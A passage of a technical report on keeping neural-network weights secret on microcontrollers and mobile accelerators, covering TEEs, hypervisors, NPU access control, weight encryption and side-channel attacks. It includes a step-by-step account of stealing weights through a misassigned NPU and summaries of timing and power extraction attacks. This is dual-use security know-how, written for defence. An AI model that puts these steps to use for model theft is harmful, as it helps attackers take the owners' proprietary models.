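The NPU reaches memory through an IOMMU, a unit that translates and checks the addresses a device uses. The hypervisor lets the NPU read the virtual machine's memory, blocks all other devices from that memory, and gives the virtual machine sole access to the NPU's registers. The chip maker's closed-source driver can then run unchanged inside the virtual machine. Whenever the hypervisor reassigns the NPU, it also resets the NPU to clear any leftover weights.

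Linux still controls the power supply. This is safe on the tested chip because the NPU and its IOMMU share a supply, so Linux cannot switch off the IOMMU's checks and leave the NPU running. A maker would have to confirm that this holds for any other chip and that a reset clears the NPU.

ASGARD protects against Linux, its applications and other virtual machines, but not against someone who can read the memory chips directly. Its security also depends on all Secure-world software, which can read Non-secure memory on these processors. The trusted part of the hypervisor had 12,000 lines of code, and ASGARD added about 2,200 more, mostly for the IOMMU.

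That count excludes the Linux kernel, NPU driver and inference engine that share the virtual machine with the weights. Moon and colleagues shrank the virtual machine's image from about 28 MB to 17.4 MB by removing unused features, but a bug in the remaining code could still expose the model. Google's *Android’s pKVM Becomes First Globally Certified Software* (2025) announced that pKVM had reached the top level of a security certification scheme for connected devices. The certification supports trust in the hypervisor, but not necessarily in ASGARD's additions or the software inside the virtual machine.

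With ASGARD, the image classifier MobileNetV1 ran 2.01% slower than without protection, including the time to hand over the NPU. Other networks slowed down more because the NPU could not perform all their operations. Each time an operation requires the processor, the NPU raises an interrupt, which goes to Linux first and then to the virtual machine. ASGARD groups these operations where the network's structure allows it, to reduce the number of interrupts.

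| Network | Exits to Linux, before and after grouping | Change in running time, before and after grouping |
|---|---|---|
| SSD-MobileNetV1 | 13 → 2 | +3.47% → −1.36% |
| SSD-InceptionV2 | 18 → 10 | +2.11% → +0.85% |
| Lite Transformer encoder | 26 → 16 | +15.16% → +6.07% |
| Lite Transformer decoder | 38 → 20 | +33.88% → +3.26% |

The changes are relative to unprotected inference, which apparently used the ordinary order of operations. Grouping might speed up unprotected inference too, so the −1.36% doesn't mean protection makes a network faster. The MobileNetV1 figure also excludes the time to pass inputs and outputs between Linux and the virtual machine.

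Other applications also slow down slightly, because the processor sometimes has to consult two sets of page tables. Wang, Shi and colleagues measured an average slowdown of 2.0% on standard tests on their own board, and 9.8% in the worst case, which is partly why they preferred TrustZone. *FlexServe* (2026) nevertheless uses a hypervisor for language models on mobile devices, isolating both memory and the NPU from a compromised operating system.

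### A realm under Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture

Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA), part of Armv9-A, adds hardware support for virtual machines called realms. The ordinary hypervisor allocates memory and processor time to each realm but cannot read the realm's contents. The hardware assigns each block of memory to one of four worlds: Non-secure, Secure, Realm or Root. Secure and Realm software can both use Non-secure memory but not each other's, so taking over the Secure world would not expose a model in a realm. Only the secure monitor, which runs in the Root world, can access all memory.

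The model's owner has to trust the monitor, the hardware, a small program that manages realms, and the software inside the realm. As with ASGARD, the owner's server can check this software through attestation before it sends the weights. The hypervisor can still prevent the realm from running, so CCA does not guarantee that the classifier will be available.

*An Early Experience with Confidential Computing Architecture for On-Device Model Protection* (Abdollahi, Maheri and colleagues, 2025) compares realms with ordinary virtual machines using eight models, from a 9 MB image classifier to a 1.2 GB chat model. Inference took 17–22% more instructions in a realm, mainly because interrupts pass through the realm manager before they reach the hypervisor. Reading inputs and writing outputs had overheads of up to 133%, but these steps made up little of the total.

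These figures come from Arm's software simulator because no CCA hardware was available at the time. The simulator counts instructions accurately but doesn't reproduce the behaviour of caches and memory, so running time may not increase by the same 22% as the instruction count. Abdollahi and colleagues called their results preliminary. They ran every model on the processor alone because CCA support for assigning accelerators to realms was still planned.

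Arm describes a newer server processor, Fujitsu's Monaka, that uses CCA and extends realm protection to assigned accelerators through the IOMMU. A separate graphics card still needs its own protection because a realm does not by itself cover the card's memory, according to *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey of secure hardware for AI agents. ASGARD works on older chips, which is a practical advantage for a battery-powered camera.

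### Disguised computation on an untrusted accelerator

A TEE that cannot control the accelerator can send it disguised weights. Many earlier systems disguised only the linear layers and returned to the TEE for every non-linear step. *Amulet* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) disguises the whole network, so each inference needs only two exchanges with the TEE, one at the start and one at the end.

A layer with a single weight shows the principle. Suppose the weight is 3, the input is 4, and the TEE chooses the secret numbers 10, 2 and 5. It disguises the weight as 3 × 5 ÷ 2 = 7.5 and the input as 10 × 4 × 2 = 80. The accelerator multiplies these and gets 600. The TEE divides by 10 × 5 and gets 12, the correct answer. Amulet does the same with random matrices *P*, *Q*₀ and *Q*₁:

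(*PXQ*₀)(*Q*₀⁻¹*WQ*₁) = *P*(*XW*)*Q*₁

The two *Q*₀ terms cancel, and the next layer's weights are disguised to cancel *Q*₁. The TEE also subtracts fresh random values from each input and has the accelerator correct for them after the first layer, so an attacker can't learn about the masks by choosing inputs.

Non-linear steps are harder. A common one, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. Applying ReLU to 5 and −3 and then adding the results gives 5, but adding them first and then applying ReLU gives 2. Amulet therefore converts the random mixing before each ReLU layer into shuffling and multiplication by positive numbers, which give the same result whether they happen before or after ReLU. It then converts the masking back. This takes four extra matrix multiplications per ReLU layer. At the end, the TEE removes the last mask and releases only the label.

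On a laptop with Intel's SGX and an Nvidia graphics processor, inference took 2.8–4.8 times as long as unprotected inference on the same graphics processor, but was 8–9 times as fast as running the whole network in the TEE. For networks in the ResNet family, the disguised version took 27–204% more storage. The TEE also has to prepare fresh masks for each inference, which took 6 milliseconds for the smallest ResNet and 0.7 seconds for a small language model. It can do this while the device is idle, so the measured slowdown doesn't include it.

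Mao and colleagues present a proof that the disguised model reveals nothing about the weights, but this claim seems too strong. Multiplying a weight matrix by invertible matrices does not change its rank (the number of independent rows), and shuffling does not hide how many values are negative before each ReLU. These numbers do not give an attacker the weights, but according to the proof, the attacker should not be able to learn them.

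Attacks on similar schemes are another reason for caution. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, found a weakness shared by several published designs. They explain that adding a fully random mask to the weights would hide them well, but removing its effect would take the TEE as much work as running the layer. Masks that take less work to remove have some structure, which attackers have exploited. In *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure*, rebuilt classifiers agreed with the originals on 94–99.5% of answers. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* shows that reusing a fixed set of masks can expose all the weights. Amulet uses different masks and was not among the schemes attacked, but it is also newer.

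### What can move down to a microcontroller

Page tables, second-stage address translation and CCA's memory checks need hardware that a Cortex-M chip lacks, and software such as uTango's kernel can only partly imitate them. The software inside the virtual machine is also far too large for such a chip. ASGARD's image is more than 30 times the size of the example chip's flash, and its virtual machine had 512 MB of memory in tests. A realm for the 9 MB classifier needed 300 MB.

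The division of labour in TZ-LLM and ASGARD is easier to carry over to microcontrollers. An untrusted operating system can schedule jobs and manage power while a small piece of trusted code controls access to the weights. A driver of about 1,000 lines would fit on a microcontroller with an NPU, if the chip lets Secure software control the NPU's memory accesses. Grouping the operations that an NPU can't perform would also help there, since it reduces the number of switches without new hardware. STML showed that microcontrollers can load weights just before each layer needs them.

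Masked computation would help little on the example chip because, as with TEESlice, both worlds share one core. Even at Amulet's smallest slowdown, a 1.16-second classification would take more than three seconds. The masks also turn small integers into arbitrary fractions. If the classifier stores each weight in one byte, four-byte masked weights would take 305.5 KB, and the chip's 512 KB of flash could no longer hold the model, the engine, the operating system and the step counter together.

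## Accelerators and direct memory access

An NPU sends its own requests to memory, as a DMA unit does, so it bypasses the MPU, the SAU and CHERIoT's capability checks, which are all inside the processor. If an attacker can control what the NPU copies, these protections won't keep the weights safe, even if they are configured correctly.

Suppose the maker replaces the example chip with a similar one that also has an Ethos-U55, a small NPU that Arm designed for microcontrollers. A compiler on a PC turns the network into a command stream, a list of instructions for the NPU. On the device, a driver writes the stream's address into the NPU's registers and starts the job. The NPU then fetches the commands, weights and input through its own DMA unit, writes each layer's output to SRAM, and interrupts the processor when it finishes (Arm, 2021).

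### From the NPU to the flash

TrustZone-M chips can stop unwanted requests at the memories and peripherals, because the gates there check requests from any source. If the maker reserves the NPU for the Secure world, a classification goes through these checks:

1. The Secure driver writes to the NPU's registers. A gate in front of the registers confirms that the request is Secure.
2. The NPU asks for the weights at 0x1803A000. Its request carries a Secure label, which comes from the NPU's own security setting.
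3. Some chips have another unit between the NPU and the bus. It looks up the address in a table, blocks forbidden requests, and sets the label on those that it passes on.
4. The gate in front of the flash compares the label with its record for that block of memory. Both are Secure, so the flash returns the weights.
5. The NPU decompresses the weights, does the arithmetic, and writes the results to the activation memory through the SRAM's gate.

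The label in the second step describes the NPU, not the program that started the job. The flash gate can't distinguish requests started by the Secure driver from those started by an attacker, so the first check matters as much as the fourth.

### How a misassigned NPU leaks the weights

Suppose a mistake in the start-up code leaves the NPU's registers open to Non-secure software while its memory requests carry the Secure label. An attacker who has taken over the operating system could then do the following:

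1. Write a short command stream that copies 40 KB from one address to another.
2. Give the NPU the address of the weights as the source and a free part of Non-secure SRAM as the destination.
3. Start the NPU. The flash gate sees a Secure request and allows it.
4. Send the copy over the radio, then repeat the job for the rest of the weights.

Two jobs would be enough to steal the 76.375 KB model. The weights would be in Arm's compressed format, which the NPU's public manual documents.

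The copy command is meant to move weights from slow flash to SRAM before a layer that reads them several times. Removing it would not prevent the theft, because an attacker could present the weights as an input image and have the NPU multiply every value by one.

The Ethos-U55 has a built-in rule against this mistake, which lets software use its registers only if that software is at least as secure and as privileged as the NPU's current setting. The two remaining risks are that the unit between the NPU and the bus could wrongly turn Non-secure requests into Secure ones, and that Secure code could run a command stream that an application supplied. Arm designed the NPU assuming that all software with permission to use it is trustworthy, so running an application's command stream on a Secure NPU would create another confused deputy.

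### Three ways to assign a shared NPU

The safest choice for a private model is to let only Secure software use the NPU. Arm published an example of this, in which an Ethos-U55 runs the image classifier MobileNetV2. Astrand's *Add trustzone application example* includes a driver for the gates in front of the memories. The Non-secure program calls `run_secure_inference`, which returns only whether the inference succeeded.

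That function takes no arguments, because the test image is part of the firmware. A real camera would also have to accept images from applications, with the same address checks as the `classify` function. Arm offers the example as guidance, and the example includes no measurements of the separation's overhead.

The drawback is that applications can't run their own models on the NPU. The trusted computing base (TCB) for the weights also includes the NPU's driver. It includes much of the ordinary inference engine too, because the processor has to run any operation that the NPU doesn't support.

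The NPU can instead be assigned to the Non-secure world. *Platform*, Toth's change to Trusted Firmware-M for Arm's Corstone-310 reference design, sets the NPU as Non-secure and privileged. Only the operating system can then program it, so the step counter has to ask the operating system to run a job. Nordic Semiconductor's *Corstone SSE-300 with Ethos-U55/U65 Example Subsystem for Arm Ecosystem FVP* describes a looser example configuration for an older design, in which the NPU is Non-secure and unprivileged. Any application could program that NPU if the operating system's MPU settings let it reach the registers.

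With either set-up, the NPU can't read Secure memory. This protects the device's keys, but a private model that uses the NPU must be in Non-secure memory, where a compromised operating system can read it. The weights can still be safe from the step counter if the operating system checks every address in the jobs it accepts. To let the NPU use weights in Secure memory, a maker who starts from this firmware has to change the NPU's assignment.

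The third option is to switch the NPU between the worlds. Arm's *ML Developers Guide for Cortex-M Processors and Ethos-U NPU* (2023) lists four things that Secure firmware must configure: access to the registers, access to the shared memory, the NPU's security level, and the destination of its interrupt. A Secure driver could change them like this:

1. It closes the registers to Non-secure software and directs the NPU's interrupt to the Secure world.
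2. It waits for the current job to end, or cuts it short with a soft reset, a reset that software triggers. The NPU completes any memory requests already under way before it resets.
3. It uses a soft reset to make the NPU Secure, and waits until the NPU's status register shows that the reset is over.
4. It runs the private model and collects the answer.
5. It resets the NPU again to make it Non-secure, then returns the registers and the interrupt.

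The NPU's security level can change only during a reset, and software can't raise it above the software's own level. The operating system therefore can't make the NPU Secure or reset an NPU that the Secure world is using.

| Assignment | Can the private model use the NPU? | Can applications run their own models on it? | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure only | Yes, hidden from the operating system | No | NPU idle when the private model is |
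| Non-secure only | Yes, but the operating system can read the weights | Yes | No protection from a compromised operating system |
| Switched | Yes, hidden from the operating system | Yes, in turn | Two resets per private job, and waiting |

The resets should take little time. The largest version of the Ethos-U55 has 48 KB of internal memory, and even if clearing it took one cycle per byte, a reset would take 0.45 milliseconds at 110 MHz. Waiting for an application to finish using the accelerator could take much longer, because it may have just started a large model. The maker has to decide whether the private model may interrupt the application's model.

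A camera that uses the NPU only for its own classifier should keep the NPU Secure. Switching the NPU between Secure and Non-secure makes sense if applications also need it, and the Non-secure assignment suits models that the owner doesn't mind publishing.

### What to clear between users

Any reset of the Ethos-U55 clears all its registers and internal memory, so the next user can't find weights there. It doesn't clear the SRAM outside the NPU, which may hold activations and any weights the NPU copied from flash in advance. The simplest solution is to always keep that SRAM Secure. If the maker wants to share it, Secure software has to wipe it first. At the speed of VECODI's Destroy function, wiping 100 KB would take about 7 milliseconds.

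Before making an ordinary DMA unit Secure, the driver must cancel any transfers that Non-secure software has queued, or one of them could run later with Secure rights.

### Encrypted weights on the STM32N6

The STM32N6, a larger microcontroller from STMicroelectronics, has an NPU that can decrypt weights as it reads them. The chip has four 448 KB memory banks for the NPU, seven times the example chip's entire SRAM. Larger models can stay encrypted in external flash.

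STMicroelectronics' *ST Neural-ART NPU* explains how this works. The NPU has ten stream engines, which are its DMA units, and two bus interfaces that connect them to memory. Each interface can store two 128-bit keys. A model goes through these steps:

1. The developer compiles the model with an option that marks all its weights as encrypted.
2. A development board encrypts the weights with its own NPU and returns them to the PC. A 20 KB model took 0.2 seconds, so the example model would take about 0.75.
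3. On the finished device, trusted software writes the key into both bus interfaces before the first inference.
4. The stream engines fetch the encrypted weights and decrypt them on the way to the arithmetic units. This adds three or four cycles of latency.

The cipher repeats its scrambling step 12 times. STMicroelectronics' *How to start with Weights encryption using ST Neural-ART NPU* describes this number as a compromise between security and latency. The company's tools use a published default key, which a device maker has to replace.

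The ciphertext also depends on the address where the weights will be stored, so neither an attacker nor the maker can move encrypted blocks around in the flash. If the camera writes each update to a free slot and then switches to it, the model's owner has to encrypt the model separately for each slot.

However, STMicroelectronics' software varies only the key at a given address. If two versions of a model use the same key and address, weights that haven't changed produce the same encrypted data. Someone who copies both versions could see which parts the owner retrained. A new key for each version would prevent this.

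The encryption covers only part of what the NPU uses:

| Data | Protection outside the NPU |
|---|---|
| Weights of layers that the NPU runs | Encrypted |
| Weights of layers that run in software | Encrypted in flash, plain in working memory during use |
| Some settings for the NPU's processing units | Plain, if the developer follows STMicroelectronics' advice on speed |
| Activations | Plain |
| Command stream | Plain |

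The processor can't decrypt weights, so layers that run in software need them unencrypted. The compiler adds steps in which the NPU decrypts these weights into a temporary part of the activation memory, which increases the memory the model needs. A developer can avoid this by choosing operations that the NPU supports. In STMicroelectronics' example, only the last of 16 steps runs in software. That step is a softmax, which turns scores into probabilities and has no weights.

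The activation memory has to be Secure because unencrypted activations can reveal the weights. The unencrypted command stream reveals much of the network's structure, and an attacker who could alter it might also make the NPU write out decrypted weights. The model's signature therefore has to cover the command stream too, and the device should check the signature on a copy in Secure memory.

### Why the key does not replace access control

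Software layers require extra steps in which one of the NPU's stream engines reads and decrypts the weights and another writes them to memory, although STMicroelectronics states that decrypted data never leave the NPU. Anyone who can program the NPU while the key is loaded can request the same transfer with an ordinary buffer as the destination, without knowing the key or breaking the cipher.

Restricting applications to an encryption service would not protect the weights either, because the cipher encrypts and decrypts with the same operation. Encrypting the encrypted weights again with the same key and address returns the plain weights. All code that can program the NPU while the key is loaded is therefore part of the TCB for the weights.

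The STM32N6 controls access to the NPU through its Resource Isolation Framework. STMicroelectronics' *Resource Isolation Framework (RIF) overview for STM32N6* describes three kinds of filter. Each request carries Secure and privileged labels and a compartment number that identifies its sender. The processor's compartment number is always 1.

| What the filter controls | Setting after a reset |
|---|---|
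| Who may program the NPU | Any software, even Non-secure and unprivileged |
| Labels on the NPU's memory requests | Non-secure, unprivileged, compartment 0 |
| Which requests may reach a memory region | Only Secure, privileged requests from compartment 1 |

If the maker forgets to configure the filters, the NPU can't read the protected memory. The chip also prevents the misassignment that would have leaked the weights from the Ethos-U55. According to *Resource isolation framework security controller (RIFSC)*, a chapter of the chip's reference manual, a hardware feature called the secure guard forces all the NPU's requests to be Non-secure whenever Non-secure software is allowed to program the NPU.

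The secure guard doesn't protect encrypted weights in Non-secure memory, though. Suppose the maker opens the flash to the Non-secure world because its contents are encrypted, leaves the NPU's registers at their reset setting, and loads the key. A compromised operating system could then use the NPU to decrypt the whole model into Non-secure SRAM. Every request would be Non-secure, as the guard requires, and every filter would allow it.

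To avoid this, Secure software has to reserve the NPU's registers for itself before it loads the key. It can then lock that setting until the next reset. The chip also blocks Non-secure attempts to reset the NPU or stop its clock while the NPU is Secure. A device that switches the NPU between worlds can't use the lock, and should overwrite the keys in both bus interfaces before each handover.

The memory settings are easy to get wrong because three separate filters protect the NPU's memory banks, one for each route into them, and software has to configure all three with the same regions. If the filter on the processor's route marked the activations as Secure but the other two did not, a Non-secure job on the NPU could still read them. Regions are set in steps of 4 KB, so 100 KB of activations fit exactly.

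The NPU can also reach a small, fast memory attached to the processor, according to *Memory and bus architecture*, another chapter of the manual. In Arm's Corstone-300 design, the NPU has no connection to that memory. Keys that firmware stores there may therefore be safe from the NPU in Corstone-300 but not on the chip the manual describes.

When a filter blocks a read, the NPU receives zeros and may continue computing with them. The maker should turn on the interrupt that reports blocked requests, so that the Secure software can discard the result. The memory filters always accept the debugger's compartment number, so the compartment check alone doesn't keep a debugger out. The debug port has to be closed or require authentication.

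### Reported flaws

The filters themselves can have flaws. STMicroelectronics' *RISAF limitation about PCIe region protection on STM32MP25xx* reports one in the same type of memory filter on a larger chip. IOActive found that some unauthorised requests to an external device still reached the bus, with their data replaced by zeros. The filter recorded an error, which software could act on. The bulletin concerns the connection to external devices, not an NPU, and doesn't describe a way to read protected data.

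CertiK's *AI Security Must Go Beyond the Model* describes two flaws in the connection between Android and the Edge TPU, a Google accelerator. Google included both in its June 2026 security bulletin, rating CVE-2026-0150 as high severity and CVE-2026-0153 as critical. The flaws have different causes, but CertiK warns that attackers may be able to use the interface between Android and the accelerator to get past its isolation, then run unauthorised operations on the accelerator or read data stored there.

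CertiK gives few technical details and doesn't say whether anyone extracted a model. The findings don't apply directly to microcontrollers, whose drivers are smaller and whose NPUs work differently. But a Secure driver that accepts jobs from a Non-secure operating system has the same kind of interface, and a bug there could expose the weights even if every bus filter is set correctly.

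## Leaks through timing, power and the model's answers

An attacker can learn about the weights without reading them, even if the maker has configured every memory region and filter correctly. The time and power needed to run the model can depend on the weights, and its answers do too. Hostile software on the camera can measure time, someone holding the camera can measure power, and any permitted application can collect answers.

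### What a shared bus reveals

On the example chip, the processor and the DMA units reach memory over the same bus. If both request the same memory bank in the same clock cycle, one has to wait. An attacker who has taken over the operating system and controls a DMA unit and a timer can measure these delays, even though TrustZone-M stops the attacker from reading Secure memory. A DMA transfer that takes longer than usual shows that Secure code was using the same bank at that moment. If the code's memory accesses depend on a secret, the delays reveal something about the secret.

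Rodrigues and Pinto, in *Hand Me Your SECRET, MCU!*, demonstrated this on a TrustZone-M chip in May 2023. They attacked Secure code for a keypad, which took one path if somebody had pressed a key and another if nobody had. The two paths used memory in different cycles, so they could tell from the delays which path the code had taken. Rodrigues, Oliveira and Pinto published the full paper, *BUSted!!! Microarchitectural Side-Channel Attacks on the MCU Bus Interconnect*, in 2024.

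The attack requires a lot of access. According to *BUSted Second Stop!*, by Barbosa, Rodrigues and colleagues, the attacker has to know the Secure code, control timers and DMA in the Non-secure world, and share a memory bank with the victim. The attacker also practises beforehand on a device they fully control. An ordinary step-counter app without access to DMA could not carry out the attack.

Long computations are also hard to trace this way. The original method checks one clock cycle per run, so a program that takes *n* cycles needs *n* runs. Barbosa and colleagues estimated that one trace of an RSA operation would take 14 years on the example chip. By the same arithmetic, tracing a 1.16-second classification of about 128 million cycles would take 4.7 years. The researchers therefore developed a faster version that interrupts the victim repeatedly. Its traces differed when the AES cipher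 encrypted different data, but they did not recover a key.

Arm replied to the 2023 presentation that the attack did not show a failure of the architecture, according to Computing's *Arm*. Arm does not claim that TrustZone-M hides control flow or memory access patterns, and it pointed out that such attacks can affect any code whose control flow or memory access patterns depend on a secret. STMicroelectronics takes the same position in *Information on software-based microarchitectural timing side-channel attacks on MCUs* (2023). It claims no protection against these attacks and leaves countermeasures to the application's developer.

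Arm's reply fairly describes what TrustZone-M promises. For a model's owner, it means that isolation covers only direct access, so somebody has to check the Secure code for patterns that depend on secrets.

### Interrupting Secure code at every instruction

A hostile operating system can observe Secure code more precisely by interrupting it. When a Non-secure interrupt pauses Secure code, the processor clears the registers before the handler runs, but the handler can still measure how long the processor took to respond. That time depends on which instruction was interrupted.

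*M-Step* (Rodrigues, Bognar and colleagues, 2026) used timer interrupts to run Secure code one instruction at a time. This is difficult on Cortex-M chips because the processor abandons or pauses some long instructions when an interrupt arrives. M-Step adjusts the timer as it goes, using measured response times. The researchers recovered full RSA private keys from a TrustZone-M enclave by following the path the Secure code took during a single run.

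Rodrigues, Bognar and colleagues (2026) explain in *USENIX Security ’26 Artifact Appendix* that the test board was the NUCLEO-L552ZE-Q. Kiri and colleagues tested VECODI on the same board, so the result applies directly to the example chip.

The flaw was in Mbed TLS, a widely used cryptographic library. Mbed TLS's *Side channel in RSA key generation and operations (SSBleed, M-Step)* (2025) rates it as medium severity and reports that generating an RSA key, or completing a partly specified one, was vulnerable in every configuration. Signing and decryption were vulnerable only with certain settings, and elliptic-curve keys were not affected. Version 3.6.5 fixes the flaw.

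If the camera uses an RSA key to unwrap the model key, an attacker who recovers the RSA key can also decrypt the model. If the camera generates its key in the factory, before any untrusted software runs, an attacker cannot observe that step. The Secure world can also hold off Non-secure interrupts during short cryptographic operations, which prevents single-stepping.

A DMA unit works without the processor, so bus measurements can continue while interrupts are held off. VECODI's uninterrupted inference would therefore stop M-Step but not BUSted. To stop both, the maker would also have to block Non-secure software from using DMA while Secure code runs, or keep the Secure code and data in memory banks that Non-secure hardware doesn't use.

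### Shortcuts that depend on the data

Neither BUSted nor M-Step recovered a neural network's weights. The RSA software took different execution paths for different keys, whereas a simple inference engine does the same multiplications in the same order whatever the weights are. Watching its memory accesses would probably reveal the layer sizes but not the weights.

An engine that takes shortcuts can leak information through its running time. ReLU turns many activations into zeros, and an engine can save time by skipping multiplications by zero. The running time then shows roughly how many neurons were active. An engine may also skip weights that are zero, or use a branch in ReLU that takes longer for positive numbers. Software routines for floating-point arithmetic often take different times for different numbers.

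Researchers have recovered weights from such differences, though not across a TrustZone-M boundary. *A Practical Introduction to Side-Channel Extraction of Deep Neural Network Parameters* (Joud, Moëllic and colleagues, 2022) describes two cases. Gongye and colleagues recovered a four-layer network from an x86 processor using the extra cycles it needs for numbers extremely close to zero. Maji and colleagues recovered networks from three small processors without floating-point hardware, including a Cortex-M0+, by timing ReLU and multiplication.

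Both attacks have simple remedies. Many processors can treat extremely small numbers as zero, which removes the extra cycles. ReLU can run in constant time, meaning that its duration doesn't depend on its input. For whole numbers, the code could look like this:

```c
int mask = -(x > 0);
int y = x & mask;
```

If `x` is positive, the mask is all ones and `y` equals `x`. Otherwise, the mask and `y` are both zero. The processor executes the same instructions either way, as long as the compiler doesn't turn the comparison into a branch.

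*Side-Channel Analysis of OpenVINO-based Neural Network Models* (2024) describes another defence, by Breier and colleagues, that makes activation functions harder to time. On a Cortex-M4, the defence increased the running time of one large layer by 2.8% to 11%.

The maker also has to check the surrounding code. wolfSSL's *BUSted* warns that a single `if` in the code around a constant-time library may reveal its result. The `classify` function could leak in the same way if it handled some labels differently. The newer Armv8.1-M processor design has a hardware feature, Data Independent Timing, that removes some timing variation, but the example chip's older core lacks it.

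The simplest leak is the total time each call takes, which even the unprivileged step counter can measure. The Secure code can hide it by always returning the answer after a fixed delay, such as 1.2 seconds, but a hostile operating system can still observe the pattern within the run. An engine without data-dependent shortcuts prevents both leaks but loses any speed the shortcuts gained.

### Why power use depends on the weights

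Constant-time code executes the same instructions for every weight, but the bits inside the processor still differ. Flipping a bit between 0 and 1 takes a small amount of current, which also produces an electromagnetic signal. Suppose the processor multiplies a weight by an input of 5 and writes the result into a register that previously held zeros. A weight of 3 gives 15 (00001111 in binary), which flips four bits, while a weight of 4 gives 20 (00010100), which flips two.

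A weight's value has only a tiny effect on power use compared with everything else on the chip. An attacker who knows the inputs can still compare many measurements with the power use that each possible weight would cause, and pick the weight that fits best. The more noise there is, the more measurements the attacker needs.

Most of these attacks require measuring equipment and physical access to the device, but O'Flynn and Dewar, in *On-Device Power Analysis Across Hardware Security Domains*, used only the chip itself. Many microcontrollers have a converter that turns voltages into numbers, normally for reading sensors. In 2019, O'Flynn and Dewar used one from the Non-secure world of a TrustZone-M chip to recover an AES key from the chip's encryption hardware. This took 160 million measurements. An attack on weights that needed as many classifications would take almost six years on the example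 camera.

The remedy is to reserve the converter for the Secure world. O'Flynn and Dewar note that this fails if the Secure code still lets applications configure the converter as they like. Moving all the software that uses the converter into the Secure world would work but add to the trusted code.

### How much of a network attackers have recovered

A single weight can be easy to recover with direct measurements. Fillo, Mikulec and colleagues (2026) recovered one exact 32-bit weight from a Cortex-M4 in *Guess My Weight*. They first made 50,000 measurements with known weights to learn how the chip's power use varied. They then needed 171 measurements of the target for a 99% success rate. The example camera takes a little over three minutes to make 171 classifications.

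This was close to the best case for an attacker. Fillo and colleagues prepared and carried out the attack on the same board, whereas a thief would have to practise on another one. Their network had only 19 neurons, including its inputs. They also targeted the first weight in the first layer, which multiplies a number the attacker chooses.

The inputs to later layers depend on all the earlier weights, so an attacker who gets one weight wrong will compute wrong inputs for the next layer and make more errors there. Joud and colleagues call this a snowball effect. They recovered precise weights from a faster Cortex-M7 but did not claim they could recover a whole network.

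Coqueret, Carbone and colleagues (2024), in *A Divide-and-Conquer Strategy for Hard-Label Extraction of Deep Neural Networks*, went further by combining measurements with the mathematics of ReLU. Their revised paper appeared in 2026 in TCHES, a journal on cryptographic hardware. Electromagnetic measurements showed whether a neuron's weighted sum was positive or negative. An input **x** exactly on the boundary satisfies:

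*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b* = 0

With enough such inputs, an attacker can determine the neuron's weights up to a common factor, then move on to the next layer. The attacker does not need to measure each multiplication exactly.

The researchers copied two networks that ran on a microcontroller and measured fidelity, the share of inputs for which a copy and its original give the same answer.

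| Network | Fidelity of the copy | Inputs made to fool the copy that also fooled the original |
|---|---|---|
| Shortened MobileNetV1 | 88.4% | 95.8% |
| Fully connected network with 1.7 million weights | 93.2% | 96.7% |

The attack in an earlier version of the paper, *A Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Non-Fully Connected Deep Neural Networks* (Coqueret, Sentieys and colleagues, 2024), requires access to the device, unlimited queries and knowledge of the network's structure. It doesn't require a second device to practise on or any scores from the model. A constant-time ReLU did not prevent the attack, because positive and negative inputs to the ReLU still produced different signals.

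A fidelity of 88.4% means the copy disagreed with the original on more than one input in nine. Such a copy may be too inaccurate for a product that has to match the original, but it would be a useful starting point for a competitor or someone who wants to fool the camera.

The strongest opposing evidence comes from *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues, 2026), which simulated attacks on trained networks using noise-free measurements. The attacker needed 5,000 measurements to make a copy as accurate as the original for an eight-layer network, and 20,000 for an 11-layer one. For ResNet18, 200,000 were not enough. By comparison, recovering an AES key took fewer than ten measurements.

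They give two reasons. The first is that activations vary less in deeper layers, which leaves less information for telling weights apart. The second is that floating-point rounding hides small differences. In a 16-bit format, neighbouring numbers just above 8 are about 0.0078 apart, so adding either 0.001 or 0.003 to 8 gives 8, and an attacker who sees only the sum can't tell which was added.

With realistic noise, recovering just the first layer took more than ten million measurements, or over four months of continuous classification on the example camera. This doesn't show that the camera is safe, because Qaiss and colleagues studied small graphics processors, which do many calculations at once, while a microcontroller does only a few at a time. If the classifier uses 8-bit whole numbers, its sums also have no rounding errors to obscure the weights, and each weight has only 256 possible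 values.

The two studies also had different goals. Coqueret and colleagues made approximate copies, and Qaiss and colleagues agree that these are much easier to make than exact ones. Nobody has yet shown exact recovery of a whole realistic network under realistic conditions. This is some reassurance for an owner who only wants to keep the exact weights secret, but not for one who fears a working substitute.

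### Masking, shuffling and a defence that failed

Masking splits each secret into random parts and calculates with each part separately. Suppose the weight is 13 and the processor keeps only the remainder after dividing by 256. It could split 13 into 200 and 69, because their sum, 269, leaves a remainder of 13. Multiplying the parts by an input of 3 gives 600 and 207. Their sum, 807, leaves a remainder of 39, which is 3 × 13. If the processor uses a new random split each time, the power used for either part alone reveals nothing about the weight.

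With masking, the processor has to do each multiplication at least twice, and non-linear steps such as ReLU are harder to split. *BlackJack* (2023) compares several designs. A masked general-purpose processor took 141 times as long as an unmasked one, which would turn a 1.16-second classification into one of almost three minutes. A RISC-V processor modified specifically for masked inference had a 2× overhead, so the same classification would take more than two seconds.

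Software masking needs no new chip but is easy to get wrong. Zeitschner and Moradi (2026, *Paper accepted at CHES 2026*) explain that chip makers keep the internal design of their processors confidential. A developer therefore may not know that the processor briefly combines two parts of a secret, for example by overwriting one with the other in a hidden register.

Shuffling adds less overhead than masking. The terms of a weighted sum can be added in any order, so the processor can choose a new random order for each classification, and an attacker doesn't know which weight a given measurement belongs to. BlackJack does this in hardware on a chip with a small Cortex-M0+ processor. It added 0.56% to the running time and 2.46% to the chip's area. On the example camera, 0.56% would be 6.5 milliseconds. Shuffling increases the number of measurements an attacker needs, whereas correct masking removes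 the direct link between power use and a weight. Like the modified RISC-V processor, BlackJack needs a new chip.

Another low-overhead defense skips some of the work at random. MACPruning, which Ding and colleagues introduced in 2025, marks some pixels in an image as important. The first layer always processes these and skips each of the others with a set probability. Each skip changes when the later steps happen, so measurements from different runs no longer line up.

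In January 2026, Casalino, Méndez Real and colleagues (2026), in *Double Strike*, showed how to get around this. Important, processed and skipped pixels left different patterns in the measurements, so the researchers could identify each kind and line the measurements up again. They tested their own implementation on a Cortex-M4, because the original code was not public:

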